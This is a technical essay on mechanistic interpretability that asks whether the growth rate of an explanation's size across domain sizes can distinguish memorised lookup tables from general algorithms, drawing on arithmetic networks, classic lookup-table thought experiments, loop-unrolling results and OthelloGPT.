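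With G rearrangements and a constant number of neurons, brute force takes on the order of G³ operations and the compact proof takes G². Since N = G², brute force has an exponent of 1.5 and the compact proof has an exponent of 1. A proof based on a detailed explanation can therefore have the same exponent as a lookup table. Comparing the real and ideal networks alone takes on the order of N operations, even though the ideal network needs only one run.

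The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force. It certified at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but nothing for roughly half of them. Wu and colleagues looked inside the networks where it failed and found that many departed from the proposed explanation. An older explanation gave no useful guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues caution that this is only weak evidence against the older explanation, since a better proof based on the same ideas might have given a stronger guarantee.

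*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) puts an upper bound on an MLP's error in modular addition by treating its neurons as a numerical approximation to an integral. Computing the bound takes time proportional to the number of neurons plus the modulus p. If the number of neurons stays constant, that time grows no faster than N^(1/2), where N = p² is the number of possible inputs. The bound covers only the MLP's approximation error, not the whole network's accuracy.

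Researchers wrote all these proofs by hand for one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a more general procedure for language models. It starts from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down the activity in several layers into one shared set of features. The proof follows the error in this description from layer to layer:

error after layer l ≤ K × (error after layer l − 1) + new error in layer l

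K is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 1, the limit on the total error is 15 after four layers and 1,023 after ten.

Some of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron, while the proof keeps only the strongest one. In a small language model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for an average of 30 per cent of the features' combined effect on a neuron. Training the crosscoder to concentrate these effects raised the share to 80 per cent, but also increased its error in reproducing the model's activity by 20 per cent. The resulting bounds are informative within a single MLP layer, but they guarantee nothing about the full model. Without a useful guarantee on even one domain, researchers cannot yet use proof length to calculate a growth exponent for a language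 model.

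## Which growth rates point to a general algorithm

Suppose a researcher has explained a network on several domain sizes, counted the parts each time and calculated a growth exponent. Getting from that exponent to a claim about algorithms takes four premises:

1. The unit of size, the faithfulness of the explanation and the accuracy of the network stay the same at every domain size.
2. The size of a lookup table grows in proportion to N.
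3. An explanation that grows more slowly than N can't be a pure lookup table.
4. An explanation that grows polylogarithmically, or not at all, covers new inputs mostly by reusing parts, as a general algorithm does.

The third premise follows from the first two if each part can hold only a limited number of answers. The fourth is a judgement about the most likely cause of slow growth, and it can be wrong.

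The exponent b also determines how much the parts must be reused. If every input needs at least one part, the average part serves at least N/S inputs, which is proportional to N^(1−b). When the domain becomes a hundred times larger, this minimum stays the same for b = 1, rises tenfold for b = 1/2 and rises 63-fold for b = 0.1.

Low exponents are stronger evidence than high ones because a low exponent at constant faithfulness shows that a compact explanation exists. A high exponent may only mean that nobody has found a compact explanation yet.

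| Exponent over a wide range | What it rules out | What could still produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Only the claim that this explanation is compact | A lookup table, or an algorithm that nobody has explained compactly |
| Near 1/2 | A table of all pairs, if the network stays the same | One stored entry per operand value, or neurons that each cover a range of constant width |
| Small but positive | Both of those as well | One copy of a rule per digit, or a separate circuit for each length |
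| Falling towards 0 | Growth like a constant positive power of N, over the range measured | One rule in a loop, a loop written out step by step, or a network that has run out of parts |

An exponent near 1/2 is ambiguous for a model that reads each number as one token, because counting what the model stores for each number is enough to produce that exponent, however the model adds.

### Machines that answer from a list

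The argument that a lookup table would have to be impossibly large predates interpretability research. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) described a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour without being intelligent. He was arguing against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to it.

Programmers first list every conversation of that length in which one party's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After each new sentence from the judge, it does the same with the conversations that match the whole exchange so far. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster".

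Block also estimates the length of the list. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. He points out that a branching tree would avoid much of the duplication. By the same figures, a tree with one reply to each possible series of 50 sentences from the judge needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries, but every further exchange multiplies its size by 10¹⁵. Block accepts that such savings only postpone the combinatorial explosion, and replies that his argument just requires the machine to be logically possible.

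One response is that an intelligent system must avoid exponential growth. Block asks whether this means avoiding it altogether or postponing it for long enough. If postponing is enough, a cleverly compressed list might pass a test of ordinary length. But requiring a system to avoid it altogether might exclude people, since human thinking may also only postpone it. Growth curves also cover only a finite range, so they can't establish that slow growth continues beyond it.

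Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, considers a version of this condition, in which an agent must be able to respond sensibly "without requiring storage exponential in the length" of the conversation. This translates directly into growth exponents. If there are N = aⁿ possible inputs of length n, then

N^b = a^(bn)

N grows exponentially with the length n, so storage that grows as any positive power of N, even N^0.1, also grows exponentially with n. Storage that grows as a power of n grows as a power of log N, or polylogarithmically. Polylogarithmic growth is a much stricter condition than the third premise, which requires only an exponent below 1.

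### Domains too large to store

Shieber also explains how a judge could rule out a memorised list without looking inside the machine. A list that covers only the questions in the test can be as short as the test. But if the judge picks questions at random, the results are evidence about all the questions the judge could have asked. A machine that can sensibly answer fewer than half of all questions has less than about a 1 in 500 chance of sensibly answering more than 75 out of 100, and less than about a 1 in 10²⁷ chance of sensibly answering more than 750 out of 1,000.

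A memorising machine that passes must therefore have stored replies to a large share of all possible questions. Shieber estimates that the accessible universe can hold at most 10²⁰⁰ bits and that English carries about one bit per character. At that rate, about 670 characters, less than a minute of speech, are enough to exceed the universe's storage. *There can be no Turing-Test-passing memorizing machines* (Shieber, 2014) shortens this length by considering the time that communication takes.

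The same reasoning works for arithmetic, without neuron counts. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. A table of all sums of two numbers below 10,000 takes about 1.4 billion bits and would easily fit. For numbers below 100,000, the table takes about 176 billion bits, so less than half of it would fit. If a model of this size gets most random additions in that range right, it can't be relying on separately stored sums.

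This rules out only an exhaustive table. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that the table in such thought experiments must be exhaustive, and must not depend on "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". But a network that makes some mistakes could realistically be relying on a set of tricks.

### Adding twenty ten-digit numbers

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque (2009) replaces the conversation in Searle's Chinese Room with addition. He imagines someone who cannot add, sitting in a room with a book of instructions. People pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and expect the totals back.

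Book A has a chapter for each possible first number, a section for each possible second number, and so on for all twenty numbers. It would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, and Levesque estimates that the universe has only about 10¹⁰⁰ atoms.

Book B has a 10 × 10 table of digit sums and a few short procedures. One adds a digit to a three-digit running total. Another repeats this for all twenty digits in a column. The last works through the ten columns from the right, writing down the final digit of each total and carrying the rest. Book D does the same with two-digit blocks and a 100 × 100 table. Book C adds the list one number at a time, using a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers.

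The table extends the example to lists of forty numbers. Books B, C and D need slightly different instructions for the longer lists, but no new sums.

| Book | Stored sums, 20 numbers (N = 10²⁰⁰) | Stored sums, 40 numbers (N = 10⁴⁰⁰) | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the whole list at once | 10²⁰⁰ | 10⁴⁰⁰ | 1 |
| B, one digit at a time | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| C, ten digits at a time | 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 0 |
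| D, two digits at a time | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

Levesque argues that anyone who follows Book B, C or D is really adding because, unlike Book A's method, the methods in these books adapt easily to other lists of numbers. The size of the table doesn't matter to him, so he includes C even though its table is enormous.

He makes an exception when the task is only to add two ten-digit numbers. Someone using Book C's device would then find each answer in a single step, which he does not count as knowing how to add. The device's exponent can be 1 or 0, depending on how researchers widen the domain. The table of pairs grows in proportion to N if they allow longer numbers, up to ten digits, but does not grow if they lengthen the list of numbers to add. As with a memorised step for three-digit tokens, researchers have to measure both kinds of change.

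Levesque also claims that once a table is impossible, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart and combine the partial results. He doesn't prove this, but it is plausible for a system that always gives the exact total. It is less convincing for a network that is right 95 per cent of the time, because shortcuts that fail on rare inputs could reach that accuracy.

### When a flat curve means a full network

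The first premise includes accuracy because an explanation also stops growing when the network runs out of parts. Suppose a network memorises sums but has room for only 100,000 of them. Its explanation has 10,000 entries for operands below 100, 100,000 for operands below 1,000, and still 100,000 for operands below 10,000. The local exponents are 0.5 and then 0, which would also fit a per-operand scheme followed by a loop.

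The difference shows up in accuracy, which falls from 100 per cent to 10 per cent and then 0.1 per cent, while faithfulness can stay high.

### Loops written out in layers

A feedforward network passes its input through a fixed series of layers and never returns to an earlier one. Like the single-layer networks for modular addition, it needs a separate copy of a loop's computation for each repetition, so its size can grow even when the program it implements stays the same.

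Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, calculated how long a description of such a network has to be. They define a simple programming language for non-negative whole numbers, with assignments, addition, comparisons, if statements and loops. They then convert any program in this language into a feedforward ReLU network that gives the same output for every input from 1 to R. (They write N for this upper limit.)

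Each variable has its own neuron, and each ordinary statement takes one or two layers. For a loop, the network has B + 1 identical copies of the layers that perform one pass, where B is the largest value any variable can reach. If the program makes fewer passes, a flag cancels the effect of the extra copies.

Their Proposition 4.1 covers a program with L statements and V variables whose values never exceed B(R). The description length of the resulting network is at most

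c L³ V² log₂ B(R)

where c is the same constant for every program. Description length means the smallest number of symbols that can spell out all the weights. The notation has a symbol for "repeat this k times", so a loop costs the symbols for one copy plus roughly log₂ B symbols for the number of repetitions. The proposition therefore limits the length of a compressed description, and does not say that the network has few layers or neurons.

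Their example program, which tests whether a number is prime, illustrates the difference. It tries every product of two numbers and multiplies by repeated addition, which takes three nested loops. It has 11 statements, 9 variables and B = R². Its input is one number, so the domain size N equals R.

The network has (R² + 1)³ copies of the innermost step. At R = 100 that is about a trillion copies, whereas a table of the primes up to 100 needs only 100 yes-or-no entries. The number of copies grows roughly as R⁶, but the limit on the network's description length grows only like log R. If researchers count layers or neurons without noticing the repetition, the measured size of a general algorithm can therefore grow much faster than that of a lookup table.

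The formula is a better guide to growth than to size. For this program, L³V² is 107,811, so even if c were 1, the limit would exceed one symbol per number until R reached about 4.8 million.

Column addition takes much less space to write out, since it needs only one pass per digit. *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2022) uses an established result that circuits can compute functions about as fast as general-purpose programs. Therefore, if a program's running time grows like a power of the input length, the size of the written-out circuit grows polylogarithmically in N. The prime-testing program does not meet this condition, because its running time grows like a power of the number itself.

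Pinon and colleagues also compare learners that always choose the shortest hypothesis that fits the data. They prove that, for some functions, a learner restricted to circuits or to neural networks without repeated weights, where programs must be written out, needs more examples than one that can choose efficient programs. The ratio between the numbers of examples they need grows almost in proportion to the number of input bits, log₂ N.

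Because separate adders for each length also grow polylogarithmically, the fourth premise is only a probable inference, even when the measurements are perfect.

Chatterjee and Sudijono give some theoretical support for connecting short descriptions with general methods. If a learner chooses, among the networks that fit n random examples, the one with the shortest description, that network's chance of getting a new random input wrong is at most a constant times L³V² ln B(R)/n. For the prime-testing program, the number of examples needed for a given error rate grows only like log R, whereas memorising individual answers takes a number proportional to R.

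But ordinary training may not find the shortest network. The new inputs also come from the same range as the training examples, and Chatterjee and Sudijono note that their results do not apply to problems longer than those in training.

### A logarithm or a small power

Over a short range, logarithmic growth can look like a small power of N. For the digit table with one copy per position, a power law with an exponent of 0.12 comes within 10 per cent of the true size at one, two and three digits.

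| Digits | N | True size | Power law fitted to the first three rows | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10² | 200 | 210 | 5% |
| 2 | 10⁴ | 400 | 363 | −9% |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 600 | 630 | 5% |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 800 | 1,090 | 36% |
| 6 | 10¹² | 1,200 | 3,270 | 173% |

If neuron counts are uncertain by 10 per cent, a researcher can't distinguish the two curves in the first three rows but could in the fourth. A pruning threshold that changes the counts by a factor of two would hide even the difference in the fourth row, so the researcher would need to reach six digits or measure size more precisely.

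### The legal moves in Othello

Othello is a harder case because its rules can look like either a long list or a short algorithm. Two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. A player may play on an empty square if a straight line from it crosses one or more of the opponent's discs and then reaches one of the player's own.

One can write a separate rule for each starting square, direction and length of line. Each row and column has 21 lines of three or more squares, for a total of 336, and the diagonals have another 182. Each of these 518 lines can run in either direction, so there are 1,036 rules. A square is a legal move if any rule that starts there applies. Only 960 of the rules matter in play, because the other 76 start on the four central squares, which have discs on them from the beginning.

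With three possible states per square, there are up to 3⁶⁴ boards, although many never occur in a game. A rule that specifies the states of three squares applies to one in 27 of these boards, and a rule that specifies eight applies to one in 6,561. Each rule therefore covers a huge number of boards, unlike an entry in a lookup table, which covers only one.

On an L × L board, the number of rules is

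2(L − 1)(L − 2)(5L − 3)/3

| Board | Rules | Possible boards (N) | Local exponent from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 68 | 3¹⁶, or 4.3 × 10⁷ | |
| 8 × 8 | 1,036 | 3⁶⁴, or 3.4 × 10³⁰ | 0.05 |
| 16 × 16 | 10,780 | 3²⁵⁶, or 1.4 × 10¹²² | 0.01 |

The list grows like L³ while log N grows like L², so the list's size is roughly proportional to (log N)^1.5, which is polylogarithmic. By the test of reuse, the list is an algorithm written out in full. One short instruction can generate it: from an empty square, follow each direction across the opponent's discs and check whether the next disc is yours.

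A network could also learn the 1,036 rules one by one, sharing nothing between its rules for the same pattern in different parts of the board. It would then have a bag of rules that happens to be complete. Both networks need the same number of rules and have the same growth exponent.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report on a transformer trained to predict legal moves, favours the second description for that network. It describes many independent decision rules, each limited to a small part of the board. One neuron, for example, helped to update the colours of discs along a particular line, but not when the same pattern appeared elsewhere. The researchers' best guess was that the network relies on these rules, although they could not rule out a shorter algorithm as well. Because the network reads a list of moves, it also has to work out which discs have changed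 colour. A count of the 1,036 legality rules would not include this work.

Researchers could help separate the two possibilities by leaving out of training every position in which one particular line makes a move legal, then testing the network on those positions. A network that had learned one rule for the whole board should recognise that the move is legal, while one that had learned each line separately should usually miss it.

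### A measurement protocol

For arithmetic, a sound measurement would need the following steps.

1. Choose one trained network and include only domain sizes at which its accuracy stays above a set level, such as 95 per cent.
2. Choose domains that each contain the previous one and span several tenfold steps in N. If the model reads numbers up to 1,000 as single tokens, operands below 5, 16, 50, 158 and 500 give four such steps and keep the sums within one token.
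3. Decide in advance on the unit, the ablation method, the inputs for the average activity and the rule for selecting parts.
4. At each size, start from the explanation of the previous domain. Add parts only until faithfulness reaches the target on both the old inputs and the new ones.
5. Repeat the count with different samples of questions to estimate its error. Over four tenfold steps, an error of a factor of two at one end changes the exponent by 0.08.
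6. Apply the same procedure to a network that has memorised random answers and to one with a hand-written adder in its weights. If the procedure can't tell these apart, its result for an ordinary network means little.

The researcher can then compare two curves:

S = a + cN^b and S = a + c(log N)^k

The constant a accounts for parts needed at every domain size, such as those that read the question. Each curve has three constants to fit, including a, so five domain sizes are barely enough. Adding a size halfway between each neighboring pair gives nine. The researcher can then fit both curves to the smallest seven sizes and check which better predicts the largest two.

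The last test uses inputs beyond the range that the explanation was built on. The researcher could build the explanation from operands below 158, then use it unchanged to predict the network's answers when at least one operand is between 158 and 499. A lookup table built from the smaller operands would have no entries for these inputs. The researcher can add new parts, such as neurons with the next longer period, only if the explanation specified in advance that larger numbers would need them.

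The test questions should include a random sample, so that the result applies to the whole range, and some hard cases, such as sums with carries through several columns. The explanation should also predict the network's mistakes, because the ordinary rules of addition predict every correct answer even if the network works differently.
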